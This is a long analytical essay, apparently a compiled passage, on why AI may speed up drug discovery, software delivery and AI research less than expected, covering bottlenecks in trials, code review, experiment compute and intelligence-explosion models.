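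The last explanation is that progress now takes more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that research effort had risen steeply in many fields while the rate of progress had not. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A bottleneck in other industries can't cause this, because Bloom and his colleagues measured progress in the chips themselves, not in what customers did with them.

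The growing difficulty of finding new ideas can explain why growth hasn't accelerated even though the number of researchers has risen, and why growth might slowly decline if that number stopped rising. But ideas become harder to find gradually, so this explanation fits the turning points in growth no better than Baumol's shift between industries does. It also doesn't explain part of Solow's puzzle. Chip makers did find new ideas, at great expense, and computing power grew enormously, so there must be another reason the rest of the economy gained so little from it.

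## Drug discovery: faster screening and sequencing, no faster flow of medicines

Drug companies also employed more and more researchers, and their tools improved enormously, yet each research dollar produced fewer new drugs. A bottleneck in production, such as in making cars, limits the one-time gain from a new technology, but if long-run growth comes from new ideas, a bottleneck in research limits how fast productivity can rise year after year. For the same reason, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, expect a lasting acceleration if AI proves to be a new method of invention.

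Medicines are a good test because regulators count them. Their main benefit is longer and healthier life, which GDP mostly leaves out, so drug discovery provides evidence about research rather than measured growth.

### Better tools, fewer drugs per dollar

Jack Scannell and three colleagues (2012) compared the two trends in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. From the mid-1990s, robots cut the cost of testing large collections of compounds against a protein by a factor of ten.

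Over the same decades, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, according to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. Scannell and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip). In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell puts the total fall from 1950 to 2010 at a hundredfold after inflation.

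A simple bottleneck can't cause this fall in drugs per dollar. If clinical trials had stayed the same while everything before them got cheaper, drugs per dollar would have risen a little and then levelled off. The cost disease explains part of the fall, because trials need doctors and nurses. If their wages rise 2% a year faster than prices for sixty years, the same trial costs 3.3 times as much after inflation. That still leaves a 30-fold fall to explain, so something else must have become harder or worse.

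### Thirteen years from target to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that a drug might act on. In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated the time, cost and success rate of each later stage. The last column includes the cost of candidates that fail. For example, about 8.6 candidates enter phase 1 for every drug that reaches the market, so that stage costs $128 million per approved drug.

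| Stage | Years | Cost per project, $ million | Chance of success | Cost per approved drug, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find compounds that act on the target | 1.0 | 1 | 80% | 24 |
| Narrow them to a few leads | 1.5 | 2.5 | 75% | 49 |
| Improve the leads | 2.0 | 10 | 85% | 146 |
| Test safety in animals | 1.0 | 5 | 69% | 62 |
| Phase 1: safety in a few people | 1.5 | 15 | 54% | 128 |
| Phase 2: first test of whether it works | 2.5 | 40 | 34% | 185 |
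| Phase 3: large trials | 2.5 | 150 | 70% | 235 |
| Regulators' review and launch | 1.5 | 40 | 91% | 44 |
| Total | 13.5 | | | 873 |

The four stages before human trials take 5.5 years. If they became instant, a drug would still take eight years to develop, 41% less than before. Drugs already in development would arrive sooner, but the number arriving each year would eventually depend on how many candidates companies could afford to test.

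If the early stages also became free, the cost per drug would fall from $873 million to $592 million, and the same budget would produce 47% more drugs. The gain is larger if the cost includes a return on the money companies tie up for years. At the 11% a year that Paul and colleagues use, the early stages account for 46% of the total, and making them free would yield 86% more drugs. Both gains are tiny compared with a hundredfold decline.

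### What got harder

Trials are the slowest and most expensive part of the process, but that doesn't explain why they became more expensive. One reason is that new drugs have to compete with old ones, which stay on the market as cheap generics. Scannell and colleagues call this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because writing a successful pop song would be much harder if every Beatles song were free and nobody ever tired of them.

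Better existing drugs also make trials bigger. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the difference it has to detect. If an existing drug already provides half the new drug's benefit, the difference is half what it would be against a placebo, and the trial needs about four times as many patients. This explanation is more specific than the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, because a new idea may be as good as the old one and still fail to beat it. But it can't explain repeated failures in diseases such as Alzheimer's, where existing treatments did little.

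Regulation is another explanation. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, the United States began to require proof that drugs were effective as well as safe. Some of the resulting fall in output was good for patients. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed 3,443 older products, it judged 1,051 of them ineffective. The 1962 change alone can't account for a decline that lasted another half-century, but Scannell and colleagues argue that regulators tighten the rules after each disaster and rarely loosen them. That could make trials steadily more expensive.

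The remaining explanation is that laboratory and animal tests are poor guides to what works in people. Scannell and colleagues suspect that the industry moved too far from observing compounds' effects in living animals towards screening huge numbers of compounds against single proteins. The screening was faster, but it may have let through more candidates that could never have worked.

### Why selection can matter more than speed

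Two thirds of the candidates in phase 2 fail, after companies have paid for all the earlier work. If companies chose candidates well enough to double the phase 2 success rate to 68%, they would need half as many projects at every stage through phase 2 for each approved drug. The cost per approved drug would fall to $576 million, slightly less than if all four early stages were free.

The benefit of better prediction is easy to calculate in a simple model. Suppose a company tests N compounds and picks the one with the highest score. The scores and the compounds' true value in patients both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of ρ between them. Then

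expected value of the chosen compound = ρ × (expected highest score among N)

with both measured in standard deviations above the average. The highest of 1,000 scores is about 3.24, and the highest of 10,000 is about 3.85.

| Compounds tested | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |

Raising the correlation between a test's results and a drug's effects in patients from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as testing ten times as many compounds. If a company switches to a test that is ten times faster but lowers the correlation from 0.5 to 0.4, it ends up with worse drugs. Scannell and Jim Bosley's *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) found a similar result with a more detailed model, in which a change of 0.1 in the correlation could offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in screening speed. The National Academies' *A Conversation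 with Dr. Jack Scannell, CEO of Etheros Pharmaceuticals Corp* describes the predictive validity of these tests as perhaps the major bottleneck.

This weakens the simple explanation that early research sped up while trials stayed slow. Much of what companies spend on trials goes to finding out that they chose the wrong drug candidate. Better early research could therefore reduce the number of trials needed, much as the telegraph let railways manage without a second track. The remaining bottleneck is knowledge of what will work in people, which company accounts don't list as a separate item.

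Sequencing may have helped most by identifying drug targets with a genetic link to disease. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drug projects were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetic evidence linked the target to the disease. Some of that advantage may come from the kinds of disease where such evidence exists.

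### The end of the decline

The fall in drugs per dollar stopped around 2010. The FDA's main drug centre approved about 24 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 46 a year from 2015 to 2024. Research spending also rose, so drugs per dollar increased less than approvals did. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues attribute the recovery partly to better information about drug targets.

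However, companies partly shifted to diseases where the old obstacles were weaker. About half of recent approvals are for rare diseases, where trials are smaller and a new drug often has no good rival. The accounting firm Deloitte estimates that large companies' expected return on research fell from about 10% in 2010 to about 1% in 2022, then recovered to about 6% in 2024. The productivity of drug research has stopped falling steadily, but it has recovered only a small part of the earlier loss.

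### AI-designed drugs in trials

The best early result for AI is rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. In a phase 2 trial that Zuojun Xu and colleagues published in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But the trial had only 71 patients in four groups, and its main purpose was to test safety.

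Other results are harder to attribute to better selection. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill whose inventors relied heavily on computer simulation, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. The pill acts on a protein that an approved drug already targeted, so its inventors had to find a good molecule but not a new way to treat the disease. Recursion, a company that uses AI to search for drugs in images of cells, dropped its treatment for a rare brain disease in May 2025 when longer follow-up did not confirm the early signs of benefit.

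Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the outcomes of trials of AI-discovered drugs in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). In phase 1, 21 of 24 candidates (88%) succeeded, compared with 54% in Paul and colleagues' estimates. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, but 10 is too few to distinguish that rate from the usual 34%. If the phase 1 rate held up and nothing else changed, the cost per approved drug would fall by about 18%. So far, AI seems to design safer molecules, but nobody has shown that it is better at predicting which ones will help patients.

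*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites evidence that AI speeds up drug discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, and in firms that know enough to filter out false positives. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, September 2026) contrasts AI's recent successes in mathematics with drug discovery, which has not sped up nearly as much.

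### More ideas than experiments

Scientists in other fields also report that experiments can't keep up. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, and about 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

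Checking AI output uses up some of the time that AI saves. Among people who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time on checks. Unlike a mathematician, who can check a proof against formal rules, a biologist may have to make a protein and test it in living cells.

These are scientists' own impressions, and Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, though he suspects many are worth considering. If most are poor, the drug industry's experience suggests that ranking them better would help more than a bigger laboratory.

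### How much AI could speed up a laboratory

Benjamin Jones models how much the research steps that AI does not improve limit the overall gain. His model has three main inputs: the share of research tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and how strongly the tasks depend on one another. He bases the third on earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that compared research teams in hundreds of fields. In the median field, the estimate corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.5. This is closer to direct evidence than studies of capital and labour in general, although it measures how well people make up for one another rather than how well machines make up for people.

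About two thirds of research spending goes to people and one third to equipment, buildings and materials. Jones first supposes that the equipment, buildings and materials become infinitely productive while people keep all their present tasks, which makes research 2.25 times as fast. If AI can improve only half of that group, because a more capable computer does not replace a microscope, research becomes at most 1.44 times as fast.

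The limit rises quickly once AI takes over people's tasks as well. The middle column follows Jones's assumption that equipment also becomes infinitely productive. The last column applies the same formula but keeps equipment as productive as it is now.

| Share of researchers' tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up if equipment also improves without limit | Maximum speed-up if equipment does not improve |
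|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 | 1 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 9 | 2.25 |
| 60% | 14 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 225 | 6.25 |

Jones therefore thinks superhuman AI could enormously speed up mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but might speed up drug development only modestly.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reached a similar conclusion in *How scientists use Claude* (2026). According to a news summary, Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the company estimates that output would rise 15- to 16-fold in some computational fields if AI did all the non-physical work. The rise would be three- to fourfold in laboratory sciences, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks. With today's AI, the estimated increase is a factor of about 2 in computing and 1.4 in chemistry, even if every scientist used it.

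The estimate for laboratories does not fully count equipment and materials. If physical tasks were 40% of all costs, the formula would give a 3.7-fold rise at σ = 0.3, within Anthropic's range. Counting equipment as a third of spending lowers this to about twofold. Robots could raise the limit, but James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds AI research systems, told Hall that robots can so far run some experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

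All these figures describe the initial jump in the rate of progress. Jones expects the effect on growth to fade when each advance makes the next one harder, because a faster laboratory reaches the harder problems sooner. Evidence suggests that advances do get harder, both in computer chips and in the economy as a whole.

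## Software written by AI

AI should meet fewer physical limits in software than in drug discovery, because programmers don't have to grow cells or follow patients. Writing code is also an information task, and the effort it takes has fallen very quickly. In 2022 the first popular AI coding tool could suggest the next few lines. By 2025 AI agents could take a written request, edit many files, run the program and submit the result for approval. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that AI now generates 75% of Google's new code, up from more than a quarter in late 2024. At the payments company Stripe, agents produce more than 1,300 accepted changes a week that contain no human-written code.

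Companies quote such figures because code is easy to count. The code's contribution to the economy is much harder to measure, and the bottleneck account implies that it is surprisingly small.

### If software were free

Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if everything software does today were done with infinite productivity. They estimate that software makes up about 2% of US GDP. Under the ceiling formula, output would rise by 0.9% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, and by 2.0% if it is 0.5.

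Those figures assume that nobody moves to other work. The table adds the gain if programmers and other freed resources do.

| σ | Gain if nobody moves | Gain if freed resources move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 8.4% |

Software doesn't have to be literally free to deliver most of this. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, uses a version of the formula that works for any speedup. If s is the task's share of costs and g is how many times more productive it becomes, output is multiplied by

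[s × g^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1))

With s at 2%, σ at 0.5 and a tenfold improvement, output rises by 2.8%, about two thirds of the gain from free software.

The 2% share is probably too low. Jones and Tonetti base it on the publishing industry, which includes companies that sell software, but banks, retailers and manufacturers also write a lot of software for their own use. A share of 4% would roughly double every figure in the table.

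The calculation also leaves out new uses. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) studies people who use AI coding agents to build their own alternatives to commercial products, but it does not directly measure whether they then cancel any subscriptions. Most new uses are probably worth less than the old ones, since a program that nobody would commission for $10,000 is worth less than $10,000 to each possible buyer. Kwa's examples from his own workplace include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, which people would not have bothered to write by hand. Such programs add a lot to output only if there are very many of them.

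A more serious omission is that firms use software to automate other work. Jones and Tonetti present the calculation as a warm-up and hold the set of automated tasks fixed, though they attribute most past productivity growth to moving tasks to machines. If cheap software let firms automate other tasks that make up 20% of all costs, and machines did them for half the price, firms would save 10% of their costs. Output would rise by about 11%, far more than from free software alone. The 1% to 2% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the gain from software's present uses, but AI coding could raise output by more.

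### How much faster programmers work

The best-known trial of AI coding tools is now mostly of historical interest. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%, as restated in METR 2026), though the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

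METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits in 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. It thinks the true speedup was likely larger than measured.

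Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, not all of them programmers. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR expected such a gap because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as making an interactive dashboard for data they already understand. These figures are the workers' own estimates, and the first trial showed that such estimates can be very wrong.

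Large field studies avoid that problem by counting what developers submit, usually pull requests. A pull request is a batch of changes that a developer asks colleagues to review and merge into the product. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that Microsoft engineers who started using AI agents in January 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The gain had not clearly faded after four months. All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two tools studied, but they found no effect when they repeated the analysis with a false starting date three months earlier.

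### From code to products

Writing code is one step in delivering software. People also have to decide what to build, review the code, test it, deploy it to users and keep it running. Dubach (2026), on his personal blog, estimates that writing code is 25% to 35% of the work. If that rough figure is right and nothing else changes, then by Amdahl's law, writing code instantly would make delivery at most 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

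*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the most direct test so far. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for autocomplete tools and for agents that work alongside the developer. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

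| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Autocomplete, fitted model | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | (starting point) | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain this pattern with weak links. Each step combines the output of the step before with human work, which stays the same. They fitted the model to autocomplete because it helps only with writing code, and the best fit has a σ of 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume. With gains written as multiples, so that a 50% increase is 1.5, the fitted model is

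gain at a step = [0.75 × (gain at the step before)^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

Applying this five times to the 228% increase in lines gives the fitted model's column. In this model, even an infinite amount of code would raise releases by only 9.5%. Agents raised them by 20%, so if the model is right, they must have helped with later steps too. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from files, commits and pull requests, which also rose by more than would be expected from extra code alone.

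The value of 0.25 is less certain than the drop from code to releases. Demirer and colleagues fitted two numbers to five data points, assumed that every step works the same way, and call the result suggestive. Some of the drop may come from how they measured output. AI tends to write longer code for the same job. Kwa reports that in METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. A release can also contain more improvements than before, which a count of releases misses. But neither problem easily explains why commits doubled while releases rose by a fifth.

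App stores show a further limit. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps aren't very good or people don't have time to find and try them. The data also leave out any useful software that companies write for their own use.

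Testing and operation are harder to count, but *The Customer Is the Builder* cites some examples. A physicist supervising a coding agent found an invalid physical calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests. Other researchers found that AI still has difficulty configuring and connecting the many parts of a large business system. In a third study, an early gain in speed came with a lasting increase in code complexity, which will make later changes harder.

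### Who checks the code

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects checking AI's output to be the main bottleneck. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), he argues that earlier digital tools mostly avoided this problem. A spreadsheet can spread a wrong number through a budget, but it doesn't make up arithmetic, and a search engine finds documents that somebody else wrote. AI produces the document itself, and its mistakes can look convincing. In 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion containing citations that AI had invented, and the opposing lawyers caught them before the firm did.

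According to Frey, the gain from AI is the time saved on drafting minus the time spent checking the draft. If a job takes ten hours by hand and checking an AI draft takes four, the work is at most 2.5 times as fast, even if drafting is instant. Checking also requires the expertise that AI was supposed to replace, and firms that stop hiring junior staff may later have nobody who can do it.

His argument is strongest where mistakes are expensive and hard to see. He cites METR's 19% slowdown as evidence, but METR's later results have superseded it. He also overstates the contrast with earlier tools, since people have always had to test software. But once they had tested a spreadsheet program, millions of users could rely on its arithmetic, whereas somebody has to check each new AI answer. AI-written code falls in between, because it needs checking when it is written but can then run many times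 without another check.

AI can also check code, and at one company it already does much of the checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. They did so in ten months. By then the firm labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and the load on each human reviewer had doubled.

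| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Output doubled, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. If human review had been essential in its old form, either output would have stalled or quality would have fallen. These results are therefore good evidence that checking became less of a bottleneck within a year.

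It doesn't prove that the code was as good as before. He and colleagues point out that many defects, service failures and pieces of hard-to-maintain code don't lead to reversals. The firm was also an unusually favourable case, with no limits on AI spending. Adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in newer parts of the code but by only 12% in parts from before 2022, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The smaller effect in older code fits METR's early finding about experienced developers on mature projects.

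AI review also works less well if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the writer. If 10% of changes contain an error and an AI reviewer catches 90% of errors, 1% of changes go through with an error. But if half of the errors come from misreading the request, and the reviewer misreads it in the same way while still catching 90% of the other errors, 5.5% go through. Better models may reduce both kinds of error, but they can't by themselves settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. Frey notes that a federal judge in Texas requires lawyers to certify that they have checked any AI-drafted text against traditional sources. As long as a rule like this is in force, it keeps a person in the process however good the model is.

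### US productivity in 2026

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is faster than the 1.3% annual growth in the decade after 2004 but slower than the 2.6% in the late 1990s.

AI coding can directly explain only a small part of it. If every American developer had gained as much over three years as the adopters of agents in Demirer and colleagues' data, productivity growth would have been higher by about 0.12 percentage points a year based on the 20% gain in releases, or about 0.33 points based on the 65% gain in pull requests. These estimates take software to be 2% of costs. Both are too high, because many developers started later or use AI less. AI may also be raising productivity in other jobs, but the national figure doesn't show how much, because it also reflects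 everything else that changed.

Output per hour also rises when firms run their staff and machines harder. Frey cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimate that, without this effect, productivity grew only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025. He contrasts this with an unadjusted 1.8%, but that was the annualised rate for a single quarter, so the adjustment doesn't account for the whole gap. Still, the low figure is a good reason not to read one year of 2.1% growth as the start of an AI boom.

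One year is also too short to settle the disagreement among forecasters. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity over the next decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that put the figure at 0.7. After ten years the two forecasts differ by more than 6% of output, which would be hard to miss, but the difference in a single year is smaller than the ordinary swings in productivity.

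If bottlenecks are the main limit, companies should spend a falling share of their software budgets on writing code and a rising share on deciding what to build, checking it and running it, much as spending on software overtook spending on hardware in the 1970s. The direct effect on national growth should be tenths of a percentage point. Even if software cost nothing, it would add about 0.4 points a year, assuming a σ of 0.5, workers who can move freely and a gain spread over ten years. Growth could rise by much more if AI also took over the later steps, or if firms used cheap software to automate a large part of their other work.

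Delayed adoption also predicts a slow start, so the reason for any later speedup will matter. The evidence so far is mixed. A study by He and colleagues found that a developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI and then kept growing with use. This looks like learning, but they couldn't separate it from the effect of better models. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted the coding agent Claude Code in its first three weeks. These adopters' gains levelled off for months and then jumped when a stronger model came out in late 2025, which suggests the tool had limited their gains more than lack of practice had.

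## AI research done by AI

Better models make programmers more productive, including some at the companies that build the next model. This loop affects how soon AI can ease bottlenecks in every other industry. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US firms have automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950. At that pace, people would still be doing half of today's human tasks in 40 years. If AI can speed up its own improvement, it may automate those tasks much sooner.

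Older technologies also helped to improve themselves. For example, computer chips run the tools used to design better chips (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). But people did most of the work of developing the next chip, so a better chip sped up only a small part of it. As AI takes over more research tasks, each advance speeds up more of the work that leads to the next one. Better software can also be used in research immediately, while a better chip may need a new factory.

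### Ideas, code and computing power

An AI researcher decides what to try, writes the code, runs an experiment, interprets the result and adds whatever worked to the next big training run. A company can get more thinking and coding by running more copies of its AI. But experiments also need computing power, and more thinking doesn't produce more chips, at least not quickly.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments and to training that did not directly feed into a released model. If AI could do the thinking at almost no cost, experiments could therefore become the bottleneck, as equipment does in Benjamin Jones's model of a laboratory.

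In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five. Two interviewees expected AI to generate ideas easily but have more trouble telling good ones from bad.

Progress can also stall if AI improves only some of the algorithms used in training, because the others end up using nearly all the compute (Amdahl's law).

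### How far a few human tasks hold back research

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a large set of tasks that are complements. AI can do a share α of them, and L human researchers do the rest. Capability gains raise α. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more work on the tasks AI can already do. Tadepalli measures that work in human-researcher equivalents and calls it effective compute. If effective compute were unlimited,

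maximum research = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The limit on how much AI can speed up research follows the same formula as the limit for an economy where freed workers move to the remaining tasks. If AI automates 90% of research tasks, all the researchers can work on the other 10%. Research then becomes up to 10 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0, and up to 100 times as fast if σ is 0.5.

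| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 (Tadepalli's baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 × L | 100 × L | about 370 × L |
| 99% | 100 × L | 10,000 × L | about 130,000 × L |

Real laboratories have limited AI labour, so they may fall far short of these figures. The next table applies Tadepalli's model at σ = 0.5.

| AI labour (effective compute) | Research with 90% of tasks automated | Research with 99% automated |
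|---|---|---|
| 9 × L | 10 × L | 10 × L |
| 99 × L | 55 × L | 100 × L |
| 999 × L | 93 × L | 925 × L |
| Unlimited | 100 × L | 10,000 × L |

If AI only becomes more efficient at the tasks it already does (moving down a column of the table), the tasks left to humans still limit a laboratory's total research, as in Baumol's model. If AI only becomes capable of more tasks (moving across a row), the same AI labour is spread across more tasks, and total research can never exceed the human and AI labour combined. In the top row, where AI is least efficient, going from 90% to 99% automation adds nothing.

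Either limit would eventually slow progress, because ideas get harder to find. With fixed chips and staff, progress can keep accelerating only if a doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both the amount of AI labour and the cap set by the human tasks.

Tadepalli estimates these two returns from recent trends. Efficiency grew by about 0.92 log points a year and the number of researchers by about 0.86, which gives a ratio of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

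He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes half the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on how METR's test tasks vary in length, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the part of the trend that came from more training compute, he gets a return of 3.45.

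The capability estimate is less reliable than the efficiency estimate in one respect, because it assumes that AI research tasks have the same spread of lengths as METR's 96 test tasks. Succeeding at tasks half the time also isn't the same as taking over a job. But the true value for capability could be much lower than the estimate and still exceed 1, while a small error in the efficiency estimate would change the answer. When Tadepalli draws his inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

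The model also leaves out compute for experiments, as Tadepalli acknowledges. This affects the efficiency estimate, which is calculated as if all past progress came from growth in the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models and that the supply of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year. If experimental compute grew as fast as the chip supply and accounted for the other two thirds of the cost, research inputs grew by about 1.08 log points a year, and the return falls from 1.07 to 0.85. Progress would then slow if the number of chips stayed fixed.

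### Can better thinking replace experiments?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers and compute substitute for each other. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages.

When research input is measured by raw compute, the estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, is 2.58, which makes the two easy substitutes. When it is measured by the number of experiments at the scale of the largest current models, the estimate is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and compute are needed in fixed proportions.

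A made-up example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies use 100 times as much of it per researcher. Their use grew by more than the price fell, which implies a σ of 2. Suppose the largest training runs also grew 1,000-fold. A full-scale experiment now costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and companies can run a tenth as many per researcher. They cut back by much less than the price rose, which implies a σ of 0.5.

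The second approach fits the worry about bottlenecks better, but its data are very weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They warn that this assumption, which makes the number of full-scale experiments the same every year, could make the estimate badly wrong. In the 2024 estimate for OpenAI, experiments and other unreleased training took nine times as much compute as final runs, which shows how uncertain the ratio is.

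If σ is below 1 and the number of chips is fixed, even unlimited AI labour can raise research effort only to a ceiling. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, AI labour can keep raising research effort, though perhaps not fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still described the evidence on this σ as inconclusive. Tadepalli's figure of 0.61 doesn't settle the matter, because he takes it from an economic model of automation and applies it to research tasks in general.

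### Small experiments and full-scale runs

Researchers can save compute by testing an idea on small models and predicting how it will work on large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is reliable, the same chips can run 1,000 times as many tests. AI could also design each test more carefully and drop bad ideas before testing them, much as better selection could reduce failed drug trials.

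Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at choosing the next step in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes 129 moments when a researcher had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction. An AI judge preferred the next step proposed by Anthropic's best model to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But when the researcher's choice had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

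Small experiments may miss ideas that work only at a certain scale. Tadepalli cites a study estimating that algorithms improved training efficiency 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depended on scale accounted for a factor of about 2,700, and everything else for 2.6. A single small test would have missed most of that gain. But the study extrapolated from smaller experiments to large scale, so a series of increasingly large tests may reveal which ideas improve with scale.

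Anthropic reports that its AI agents researched how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. However, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Small tests therefore ease the bottleneck without removing it. A fixed ability to extrapolate from them gives a one-time gain, so AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating for the gains to continue. Large training runs also take time, sometimes three months or more, although companies can improve a finished model somewhat without starting again.

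An episode at OpenAI suggests that compute is already scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to one kind of Astra training fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, though this doesn't show how valuable they were.

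### How much of the work AI does

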